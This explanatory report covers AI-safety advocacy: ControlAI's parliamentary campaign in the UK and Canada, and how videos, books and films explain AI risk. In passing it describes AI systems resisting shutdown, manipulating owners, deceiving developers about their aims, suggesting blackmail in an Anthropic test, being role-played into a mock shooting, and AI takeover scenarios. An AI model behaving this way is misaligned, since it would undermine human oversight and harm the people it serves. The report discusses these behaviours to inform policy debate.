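Mass_Driver argues that the ratio of researchers to advocates should be reversed. Policy research can reduce the danger only if someone persuades a government to act on it, so one more researcher adds little when there are hardly any advocates to use the findings. This is true of papers that nobody takes to a legislator. But research also helps people decide which law to ask for, and an advocate who effectively promotes a bad law does harm. García Martínez agrees that advocacy urgently needs more money, though she puts less weight on the ratio and says she relies on a lot of research in her own briefings.

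A reader replied that AI companies would adopt good technical safety methods voluntarily, so developing them seemed more promising than trying to out-lobby an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars. Mass_Driver answered that the comparison was only with governance research, not technical work, and the reader agreed.

Another objection is that advocacy can backfire. One reader argued that advocates took their ideas to the Biden administration, and that Republicans came to oppose a fairly neutral subject once Biden acted on it. Mass_Driver advises insisting on sponsors from both parties and giving advocates about four hours of training so that they stop making comparisons with global warming and Covid. This should help in meetings, but training can't stop a president from adopting the cause and making it partisan.

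The policy writer Anton Leicht worries that if even California could not enact a fairly minimal AI safety bill, legislators elsewhere may conclude that the case for one is weak. Mass_Driver replies that the industry would have fought the first serious bill whenever it came. That is probably true, but it doesn't address Leicht's concern about how a defeat looks to everyone else.

The Center for AI Policy ran out of money and closed in 2025. It had held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and three offices had accepted its changes to their draft bills, one of which gave more power to a safety office. A former employee blames funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy, and estimates very roughly that direct advocacy receives $20 million of the $800 million a year that goes to AI safety. American tax law contributes to the small share, since donations to groups that mainly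 lobby are not deductible and many foundations can't easily make them.

The same account also lists the Center's own mistakes. It hired too quickly, its staff disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. Other advocacy groups found funding in the same period, so the closure is weak evidence that funders reject advocacy itself. The former employee answers "we don't really know" when asked whether the work had made a difference, and that uncertainty must have made it hard to raise money.

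### How much to ask for

Campaigners have to decide how frankly to describe the danger and how strict a law to request. These choices are separate, so a group can talk about extinction and ask for something small, or talk only about fraud and ask for strict licensing.

The case for modest laws is that they can pass soon and would be an improvement, since there are almost no rules now. Mass_Driver wants developers to have to consult an outsider, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before they release a model that cost a billion dollars. Company heads collect much of the profit from an early release and bear little of the harm, so a second opinion should help. The Center estimates that even a strict version would cost the whole industry about $1 billion a year. If each life is valued at $1 million, a law with a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a billion deaths would be worth $1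 trillion.

This calculation makes almost any law seem worth passing, so the conclusion depends on whether the law would reduce the risk by that much. Mass_Driver says that Biden's executive order on AI would have reduced the risk only slightly, because a company could have reported that its model seemed dangerous and then released it anyway. Legislators who pass a small law may also think they have dealt with the problem.

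Time pressure is a reason to favour modest measures, though. Mass_Driver calculated that a bill with massive support in May 2025 might have produced working rules by October 2027. If advocates had to build a mass movement first, the rules would take until about 2030. Someone who expects superintelligence before then has good reason to accept whatever can pass now, unless they think nothing short of a ban would help. García Martínez argues for a prohibition because she thinks nobody can develop superintelligence safely or controllably. But the statement she asks members to sign also presents binding regulation as a way to reduce the risks.

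The argument for frankness is that lawmakers can't act on a danger nobody has mentioned to them. The think tank CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Many of the organisations may not share the concern, so the count doesn't show that they were hiding it. But CeSIA's head describes a joint submission by about ten groups that named no specific risk, even though most of them had signed a public call for limits on AI. They feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would ignore the rest. CeSIA refused to sign, although it had removed the page about risks from its own website, which its head now regrets. Even so, its head accepts that being blunt in a first meeting can be a mistake if the recommendation makes sense without it.

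García Martínez advises campaigners to decide which parts of a proposal are essential and concede the rest. For example, someone who thinks a carbon tax and a market in emission permits would both work can accept whichever the legislator prefers. The advice is sensible but doesn't settle the dispute, since people who want a ban consider it essential.

ControlAI's British statement is the closest thing to a test of whether frankness works. It kept the word "extinction" against the advice of MPs and staffers, who had misjudged what their colleagues would accept, and still attracted more than 100 signatures. García Martínez concludes that campaigners should need a lot of evidence before giving up a core message. That may be good advice, but campaigners who ignored such warnings and failed are less likely to write about it, so one success doesn't show that ignoring them usually works.

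The statement contains only the experts' warning and no call for a ban, so its success isn't evidence that legislators would support one. It does show that a campaign can combine a frank warning with a modest request. This also helps if the campaign later asks for more. When García Martínez began to argue for prohibition, the members who had signed already knew why. If the first statement had left out extinction, she would have had to explain why she hadn't mentioned it before.

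## What have the briefings led to in the UK and other parliaments?

By autumn 2026, ControlAI's British campaign had more than 125 supporters in Parliament and the devolved legislatures. Some of them had brought about two debates in the House of Lords, an amendment on emergency shutdowns and a bill to ban superintelligence. The government opposes the bill, which has little chance of becoming law. ControlAI has also been briefing legislators in Canada, where committees have held hearings on the subject.

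### How the number of signatories grew

By May 2025, about two dozen of the lawmakers briefed by García Martínez had signed ControlAI's statement. On 22 December, ControlAI claimed over 100 supporters on its website, a figure that the House of Lords Library, which writes research briefings for peers, repeated. lgonza counted 125 on 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125".

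The figures all come from ControlAI, but it publishes the signatories' names, so a false claim of support would be easy to expose. Growth seems to have slowed, from about ten new signatories a month between May and December 2025 to fewer than six a month until May 2026, and apparently few in the three months after that. The most willing members had probably signed by then, and ControlAI had also started asking its supporters for more than a signature.

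### Two debates in the Lords

In January 2026, ControlAI helped two peers who raised the subject in "questions for short debate". In these, one peer puts a question to the government, others make speeches of a few minutes, and a minister replies, but there is no vote.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, spoke first on 8 January. He asked how the government would keep advanced AI "safe and controllable" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He quoted a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He also thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, which, like Parallel Parliament, republishes the official record.

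The debate also led the House of Lords Library to write a briefing for peers on loss of control. The Library described how it might happen and summarised ControlAI's call for a ban, but added that, according to experts, existing AI systems could not undermine human control. It also noted disagreement about when, if ever, AI would become a serious danger. Peers who read the briefing saw some of the opposing arguments that ControlAI's own briefings leave out.

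On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Of the ten peers who spoke before the minister, five favoured a moratorium or a ban, and the other five thought one unwise or unworkable (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Hunt argued that countries had reached arms agreements in equally bad times, such as the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also cited the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, said that a moratorium would be highly desirable but that the United States would not agree to one while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an independent crossbencher, thought nobody could enforce a moratorium and instead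 supported a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. He also wanted the government to consult on the pros and cons of making companies open their models to the AI Security Institute. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, currently relies on voluntary agreements.

Lord Markham, another Conservative, was worried that North Korea or al-Qaeda would carry on in secret while Britain stopped. Hunt had proposed an international moratorium, not a British one, but the same problem would arise if some countries secretly broke it. Markham also claimed that superintelligence would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. That is doubtful as long as the most advanced AI needs enormous data centres, though it could become true if computing becomes cheap enough.

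Parts of the debate closely resembled a ControlAI briefing. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who has signed the statement, told the House that AI systems "are grown" and that Anthropic's chief executive had admitted people understand only 3 per cent of how they work. García Martínez uses both points in her pitch. But Clement-Jones had co-chaired Parliament's cross-party group on AI for nine years and would almost certainly have spoken anyway. The briefings probably did more to shape his arguments than to interest him in the subject.

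The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, didn't say whether the government would propose a moratorium. She said existing regulators would deal with most AI at the point of use, that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, and that she could not speculate about legislation. Ministers were willing to discuss the danger. In a written answer of 3 December 2025, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, accepted that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). When Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who campaigns with ControlAI, asked about superintelligence on 3 February, Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

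The campaign statement asks for binding regulation, but the government became less committed to it while the campaign was gathering signatures. Labour promised such regulation in its 2024 manifesto and again in that year's King's Speech. In March 2025, a minister said a consultation would follow "in due course". By June, the Guardian was reporting that ministers had put off a short AI bill in favour of a longer one in the next session. In December, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told MPs she was thinking more about specific areas than about "a big all-encompassing bill". Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, complained in a LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), that competing priorities had delayed the promised law.

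### A power to switch AI off

Three months later, on 18 March 2026, Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru tabled an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's help. The amendment would let the secretary of state order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an "AI security or operational emergency". To qualify, an emergency would have to be reasonably likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale, seriously weaken national security or cause severe harm to human life.

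The secretary of state would also have to report on what might cause such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI. This part of the amendment was closest to ControlAI's larger aim, because it would make the government formally treat superintelligence as a threat to national security.

An off switch is easier to support than a ban because a member who doubts that superintelligence is possible may still want a way to stop a system that is attacking a hospital network. But a British minister can't order the shutdown of a data centre abroad. Berger told Ahmed that the UK relies completely on American and Chinese models. The amendment would be of little use if one of these caused an emergency while running overseas.

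lgonza describes the tabling of NC12 as the first time Parliament had considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk. But tabling only puts a proposal on the list, and in early May the Commons had not yet considered it. An amendment from a dozen backbenchers usually fails unless ministers adopt it.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel's next attempt was a bill that ControlAI had written. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists the attempt among the business for 8 September.

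In a speech about sovereignty, Sobel told MPs that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the EU. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes these remarks and notes that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a similar bill in the United States.

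ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. An individual who intentionally or recklessly develops such a system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or a tenth of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order the system destroyed.

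Nobody can safely test such a definition by building a system to see whether it would defeat the army. ControlAI therefore also proposes restricting "precursors", its term for steps towards superintelligence. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and for what. Developers would have to take precautions against improving their systems' ability to break into computer networks, manipulate people into harmful acts, acquire money or develop dangerous technology such as weapons. Work on AI that does AI research largely by itself would be a crime with the same maximum penalties, even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

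Much of the bill's practical effect would come from these restrictions. Supporters can reasonably say that a ban has to stop companies well before they reach what it forbids. But a member who agreed to "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" may be surprised that the bill could punish automating research with life imprisonment.

The bill is unlikely to get that far. Sobel is not a minister, so it is a private member's bill, and the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable. The Commons normally gives such bills only 13 Fridays in a session, and MPs who did well in a ballot get priority. Opponents can keep talking until the time runs out. Most of these bills therefore fail unless the government helps them.

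A bill can be well received in one House and still fail, as an earlier bill to regulate AI did. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, introduced it in November 2023. It reached its third reading in the Lords in May 2024 but never got to the Commons, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2023). He tried again on 4 March 2025, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) records no progress after that day's first reading, which is a formality.

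MPs who introduce such bills usually know this. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) says they often want to draw attention to an issue, and the law firm Bird & Bird adds that their bills can influence legislation indirectly. Sobel's bill is better judged by whether it makes a ban, or a weaker measure, easier for others to support than by whether it passes.

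The briefings led to a letter on 11 September, in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer, to back the bill and use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). They came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats, the Scottish National Party and other parties.

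The letter is much better evidence of support for a ban than the original statement, which doesn't ask for one. If all its signatories came from the 93 Westminster members who had signed the statement by May, about three-quarters of that group went on to support a ban. Some signatories may have been new, so the share could be lower. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, so members may have been more willing to sign than in the spring.

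The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November. It isn't clear whether MPs reached the bill that day.

### Was the campaign unusually fast?

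lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, which they chose for their variety of method, size and political setting. For each, they estimated how many supporters it recruited, how quickly, with how many staff and with what advantages at the start. They concluded that ControlAI was at or near the top for speed and had achieved this with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. They also recommend giving it more money. They declare their ties to ControlAI as a conflict of interest, and they let the group comment on a draft.

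The table uses their figures. The yearly rates are simple averages, left out where the supporters were not parliamentarians.

| Campaign and year it began | Supporters | Period | Per year | Staff on parliamentary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, 2020 (climate and nature) | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, 2011 (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
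| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, 2005 (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, 2022 | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2 |
| Conservative Environment Network, 2010 | 130 or more MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 |
| Results UK, 1986 (parliamentary groups) | 375 or more parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge, 2025 | 1,152 councillors | 2 months | – | 1–3 |
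| Greenpeace Climate Vote, 2023 | 223,737 voters | 12 months | – | Unknown |

ControlAI has recruited MPs at about the same rate as Zero Hour, the campaign lgonza considers the closest match. ControlAI had about 46 MPs after 16 months and Zero Hour had 192 after five and a half years, or roughly 35 a year each. The People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast. ControlAI is ahead of Zero Hour if peers are included, with about 70 supporters a year against 45. Its lead is larger still if we count all its supporters, but only 93 of them sat at Westminster, whereas all of Zero Hour's did. Peers' support is worth having, but they risk less by signing because they don't face voters.

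The length of the campaign is also uncertain. lgonza counts from December 2024, ControlAI says it has been briefing lawmakers since November, and García Martínez counts briefings from September. A September start would make the campaign about 20 months long and cut the overall rate from 94 a year to 75.

ControlAI was not clearly more efficient than Zero Hour either. It recruited about 23 Westminster members a year for each person working on Parliament, compared with between 22 and 45 for Zero Hour. lgonza also compares the 8.9 per cent of parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement with the 6.8 per cent of councillors who took the Palestine pledge. The 8.9 per cent figure appears to divide all 125 signatories by the roughly 1,400 members of the two Westminster houses, although 32 of the signatories sit elsewhere. Counting only the 93 Westminster members gives about 6.6 per cent.

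lgonza's best point is that ControlAI had an unfamiliar cause. When it began, Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk. Zero Hour started after Parliament had adopted a net zero target, and the People's Pledge had 61 per cent public support for a referendum before it even launched. Boris Johnson signed within ten days. It is remarkable that a small group with no contacts can be compared with these campaigns at all. But lgonza considers only what each campaign had at the start. ControlAI later benefited from the MI5 warning and from a steady flow of alarming news about AI.

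The comparison also depends on how much each campaign asked of its supporters. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as "high", the same rating as backing Zero Hour's detailed bill. That seems too high for a short email endorsing a promise already in the governing party's manifesto. Signing the letter in support of Sobel's bill would deserve the rating more.

Recruiting supporters quickly doesn't guarantee a change in the law. A climate bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the Big Ask began and became law two years later. Zero Hour has nearly twice as many supporters as ControlAI, but lgonza doesn't credit it with any legislation. Campaigns can also lose supporters at elections, as the Conservative Environment Network did when it fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI is less vulnerable to such losses because its supporters come from several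 parties and about half of those at Westminster are peers.

### Canada and Germany

ControlAI's campaign has moved even faster in Canada than in Britain. lgonza reports that one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, or 11 a month. In Britain, three people held about ten meetings a month in total. Part of the difference may be that the Canadian campaign had a tested pitch from the start and could point to the list of British supporters. Some of the meetings may also have included several lawmakers.

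These meetings led to several hearings on the risks of superintelligence, according to lgonza, and ControlAI has begun a campaign in Canada to prohibit its development. Hearings can be more useful than the short debates in the Lords, because a committee can question experts at length and hear from people who disagree. But lgonza doesn't say who requested the hearings or what else the committees were studying. Canadian legislators might well have wanted to hear about AI anyway, so it's hard to judge how much the meetings contributed.

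ControlAI is also active in Germany, but there is no comparable evidence of results.

### What might have happened anyway

Parliament would have discussed AI without ControlAI. Lord Holmes's first bill had been through the Lords before the briefings began, and Lord Clement-Jones introduced one on the public sector's use of AI on 9 September 2024, at about the time they started. Neither bill proposed banning superintelligence. On 10 December 2025, the MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety thanked a colleague and the writer of the book *Driven to Extinction*, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. Members were evidently hearing about extinction from more than one source.

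ControlAI's contribution is clearest in the documents it wrote or helped to write. Someone else might have proposed a ban eventually, but probably not one with these offences and penalties in September 2026. The July attack can't explain Sobel's involvement, because he had called for a law to steer companies away from superintelligence seven months before it and tabled his amendment in March. The attack more plausibly explains some of the 70 signatures on the letter.

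ControlAI's influence may sometimes be greater than it appears. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, argued for a British ban on superintelligence in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* without mentioning ControlAI, though he did mention joining more than 800 public figures in an earlier call for a prohibition. He also wrote that a nuclear weapon cannot "improve itself, replicate itself, or resist being shut down", whereas superintelligence could do all three. Sobel listed the same three abilities in the same order in his speech. Both may have used ControlAI's material, or they may simply have repeated an argument that many campaigners use.

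Supporters can also have their own aims. Berger told Ahmed that success for her would mean formal recognition of the threat from superintelligence and heavy investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. ControlAI can take some credit for recognition becoming a parliamentary demand, but investment in British AI is a common ambition in British politics and did not come from a campaign about extinction.

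The largest change in the government's position came on 30 November 2026, when Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the G20 presidency. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that he wanted the G20 to sign it in November 2027. The letter had asked him to use the presidency this way, and Sobel had made the same argument in PoliticsHome. But Ed Miliband had already promised in September to make control of AI central to the presidency.

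Burnham pointed to other influences. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions a briefing from the AI Security Institute and his conversations with Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. He also cited a recent cyberattack on the welfare department in which the attackers used AI. His four proposed guardrails include human control and independent checks on developers, but not a ban. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, though probably under Burnham's predecessor. The support of 70 parliamentarians may have made it easier for him to speak out, but nothing he has said suggests they persuaded him.

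## What explainer media exist, and how do they explain AI risk?

A briefing usually reaches one legislator at a time, while a popular video can reach millions of people. But the video's maker isn't there to answer questions, and viewers leave as soon as they get bored. To deal with this, some video makers, authors and film directors carefully teach a single idea, while others tell a story about the future or film people arguing. The choice affects how many people listen and which parts of the argument they hear.

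### Lessons and fables

Robert Miles, a British YouTuber, makes videos about AI safety for people who are curious about computers but have no training in AI. Each video usually explains one idea from research. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch asked people to name someone who makes videos about AI safety. Nearly all of them thought of Miles first, and a few said they worked in AI safety partly because of him. He had been making the videos for about ten years by then.

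A good example is his 2017 lesson on the "stop button" for the YouTube channel Computerphile. It starts with a robot whose only goal is to make a cup of tea. The robot is about to tread on a baby on its way to the kettle, so its owner reaches for the off switch. The robot fights back, because it can't make tea if it is switched off. The owner then changes the goal so that being shut down scores as many points as making tea. The robot immediately hits the switch itself, since that is easier than making tea. If the owner moves the switch out of its reach, the robot has a reason to frighten the owner into pressing it.

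Each repair fails for a reason that viewers can check without knowing anything about computing. The lesson also deals with two mistakes that García Martínez often meets in Parliament: that a dangerous machine must be conscious or evil, and that adding an off switch is enough to make it safe. But the robot is imaginary and pursues one goal with perfect consistency, and no chatbot is that simple. Viewers who follow every step learn why an off switch might fail, but not how likely this is in a system that a company might build.

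Rational Animations presents similar ideas as cartoons for a general audience. A reader of Abramovitch's comparison pointed out that the channel had more views than any other listed. Its 2023 video *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* adapts an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2007. Viewers imagine owning a machine that can bring about any outcome they describe. Their mother is trapped in a burning building, so they ask the machine to get her as far away from it as possible. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If they also ask for her to be alive, she might survive with terrible injuries, and there is always something else they forgot to mention. The conclusion is that such a machine is safe only if it shares all of its owner's values.

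People will remember the burning building long after they have forgotten a definition. But the machine in the story takes every request literally, and a modern chatbot can usually work out that someone who wants their mother out of a fire wants her alive. Defenders of the fable can answer that an AI system might understand a wish and still not aim to fulfil it. That is a more serious worry, but viewers would need a separate explanation of why a system might turn out that way.

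### A future with dates

Unlike the tea robot and the wishing machine, *AI 2027* is an attempt to explain, almost month by month, how a catastrophe would come about. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and four co-authors released it in April 2025. That summer 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, turned it into a video for its new YouTube channel, AI in Context. The team expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views, but the video had 8.9 million by December 2025, according to the team's own account, *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two*.

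In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that write code and uses them for AI research, so each new generation arrives sooner than the last. China steals one of the models, and after that neither the American nor the Chinese government wants to slow down. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system has been deceiving them about its aims, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using it, and a few years later the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and humanity survives, but a handful of people end up with enormous power.

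Nobody in the story has to be stupid or wicked, because each decision looks reasonable to someone afraid of losing a race. That makes it much easier to imagine people building something they can't control. The team thinks the story also kept people watching. The video looked more like cinema than most of YouTube because the producer came from film and the presenter, Aric Floyd, used to act. The team had planned something closer to an ordinary news explainer and calls the result "kind of a lucky accident". Some early viewers came from 80,000 Hours' mailing list of 500,000 people, but the share of people who clicked on the video rose later, as YouTube showed it to a wider audience.

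Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable, because every extra step also has to come true. Matt Reardon criticised the video for not really making an argument, and some YouTube commenters found it too speculative or alarmist. A reader of the retrospective complained that viewers might not realise how heavily the scenario depended on its authors' guesses. The second ending partly answers the objection that the story shows only one path, but the average viewer watched 29 per cent of the video, so many must have left long before the committee had to choose.

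The team's second long video told the true story of how Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. Reardon thought it made a better argument than *AI 2027*, but it had far fewer views, with 2.7 million by December. Some commenters thought the video was too hard on Musk and others thought it was too soft, a dispute that a story about a fictional company would have avoided.

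Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, has moved from news about the industry to invented stories. He told creators in Berkeley that stories of AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Some of his videos lay out different ways a superhuman AI could take over, so a regular viewer is less likely to mistake one of them for a prediction than someone who sees only one video.

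### A book-length case

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published on 16 September 2025, calls for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, it has three sections: an argument that superintelligence would be deadly, a story about how the end might come, and an explanation of what people would have to do to survive.

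Their case starts from the idea that AI is "grown, not built", which García Martínez also uses in her briefings. Training rewards the right behaviour, but the aims behind it may not be the ones the trainers intended. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar contains energy. People then invented sweeteners that contain almost none. They argue that a superintelligence with similarly skewed aims would want resources to pursue them, would have no particular reason to leave any for humans, and would win if it came to a fight. Since this would be true whoever built the system, they conclude that nobody should build one.

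The story that follows is about Sable, an invented AI that escapes its makers' control. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as only one possible route to extinction and argue that their conclusion doesn't depend on it, just as someone playing the best chess program can't predict its moves but can be quite sure it will win. This is a better defence than anything in the *AI 2027* video, but both sides in chess start with the same pieces, while an AI system would start out dependent on people for its electricity and computer chips. A critic can accept that the AI would be cleverer than humans and still doubt that this would be enough for it to win.

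Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares, its president, are deliberately blunt. MIRI's staff think the public is tired of carefully tested phrases and might respond to someone who states the danger plainly. More moderate campaigners think caution keeps them on good terms with governments, universities and companies. Astral Codex Ten notes that each side sincerely believes its message and also thinks it makes for better publicity.

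Soares described a further aim in his announcement of the book, *Eliezer and I wrote a book*. He wrote that if public figures suddenly started talking about the danger, it would no longer seem like something people had to discuss "in hushed tones". This aim again relies on common knowledge, so even people who never open the book can help, provided they notice that others are talking about it.

*IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* records that the book reached seventh place on the New York Times list for combined print and electronic non-fiction, and eighth for hardbacks. These rankings are relative, so they don't show how many copies were sold. Representative Greg Casar read it, but anyone who will spend several hours on a book with this title is probably quite interested already. People who see only the cover get the book's conclusion without its reasons.

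### Watching other people work it out

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 2026 cinema documentary, is for people who wouldn't read such a book. Its director, Daniel Roher, is about to become a father and fears that AI will destroy everything he cares about. He interviews some of the best-known people in the field, including Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and heads of AI companies, to find out whether this is the best or the worst time to have a child. The title suggests that he ends up somewhere between apocalypse and optimism.

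Roher can ask the basic questions that an audience would be embarrassed to ask, and viewers can understand why a future parent wants the answers. In *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!* (Shapira), Tremper, one of the film's producers, recalls watching it with his father, who leaned forward, said "Wow" and "actually fully got it", though a producer's father is a friendly audience. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026, but it is free to watch, so this is a poor guide to how many people saw the film.

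When experts disagree on screen, viewers have little to go on except who seems more trustworthy. The director also decides who appears and for how long. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the campaigners, objects that many of the loudest voices in the film belong to "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Even convinced viewers may not act. Liron Shapira, who interviewed Tremper, worried that people often agree with such discussions, call them food for thought and then forget about them. The film's website invites viewers to add their voice "to demand a seat at the table", but this leaves open what they should ask for.

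Shapira is a software engineer who has hosted the show *Doom Debates* since 2024. He wants it to be accessible to a mainstream audience. In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, he reports over 20,000 hours of viewing on YouTube and 10,000 podcast downloads a month. Guests have included a Nobel laureate and passers-by. In one episode, *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, he talks for nearly two hours to two Hollywood producers who lost their jobs early in the AI boom and now host a podcast about it.

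For the first half-hour they discuss lay-offs, sponsors and data centres, which the guests know more about than he does. Then he asks each of them for her "p(doom)", the probability she gives to an AI catastrophe, and describes the future he thinks most likely. In his view, the obvious way for AI to take over is to have humans work for it. They discuss whether researchers could avert disaster by learning to see what goes on inside AI systems. He then runs through the usual objections, a routine he calls the "doom train", to see at which one a guest gets off. Sophie thinks people will die but the rest will band together and fight back, so they later discuss whether that could work.

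This format shows exactly where somebody stops agreeing and, unlike a book or cartoon, lets them reply. But Shapira has heard most of the objections many times, while his guests may be hearing his replies for the first time. A guest who can't answer on the spot will look to the audience as if they have lost the argument, even if they haven't. Few newcomers will spend two hours on a subject they have only just heard of.

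### Clips and titles

Newcomers are more likely to see a short clip. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* describes one from the channel Inside AI, with more than 300,000 views, in which someone gets a humanoid robot to play a role and the robot, as part of that role, "shoots" a person with a fake gun. Viewers can grasp it in seconds and conclude for themselves that a few words might be enough to get a machine to do something dangerous.

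The clip doesn't tell viewers how often the robot refuses, or how a prank with a toy gun relates to an AI system escaping human control, so they can't judge whether that conclusion is right. People in the comments were alarmed, and some felt hopeless. IBTimes UK describes such clips as "built for intensity rather than action".

Longer videos have a similar problem, because people use the title to decide whether to watch. Spartz made one about an experiment in which a chatbot built by Anthropic suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Hardly anyone watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then got 10 million views. But many more people scroll past a title than watch the video, and they see "murder" without the explanation that researchers had set up the situation as a test.

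Short videos can correct false claims as well as spread them. In July 2026 Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator, made a TikTok debunking false claims about how much water data centres use. It got more than 6 million views and over 800,000 likes, while an influential essay by Andy Masley on the same subject had 452 likes, according to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*. People like posts much more readily on TikTok, so the difference in influence is surely smaller. NessAiver then needed another video to add nuance. The subject suited a short video because a single false claim needs only one correction, whereas the case for extinction risk has several steps and viewers may doubt any of them.

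### Training new creators

NessAiver made the video at one of two residential programmes that set out in 2026 to find people who could explain AI risk better than researchers do. The Frame Fellowship in San Francisco took creators with some experience, including former climate activists and someone who used to make videos about books. Plz Don't Kill Us in Berkeley, which MIRI partly funded, also took beginners. The figures for Frame come mostly from its co-founder's account, *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*.

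| | Frame Fellowship, first cohort | Plz Don't Kill Us |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Eight weeks, January to March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Participants | 11, from over 150 applicants | Nearly 60 |
| Rule | 60 per cent of their content had to be about AI's impact on society | One video of at least 15 seconds every day, on almost any subject |
| Output | More than 260 pieces of content | Up to about 1,800 videos, if nobody missed a day |
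| Known reach | More than 7 million views, by Frame's own estimate | No total; one video passed 6 million |

At Frame's closing event, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research warned the fellows against terms such as "recursive self-improvement", which means AI that makes itself more capable, because ordinary people don't use them and "no one will understand you". He had learned to talk about the subject by striking up conversations with strangers in bars, airports and taxis and telling them, "I think we might all die." They usually wanted to hear more. This approach is almost the opposite of García Martínez's, which opens with an appeal to authority. A stranger in a bar can enjoy the conversation even if the claim seems absurd, but a politician has to consider how it would look to take it seriously.

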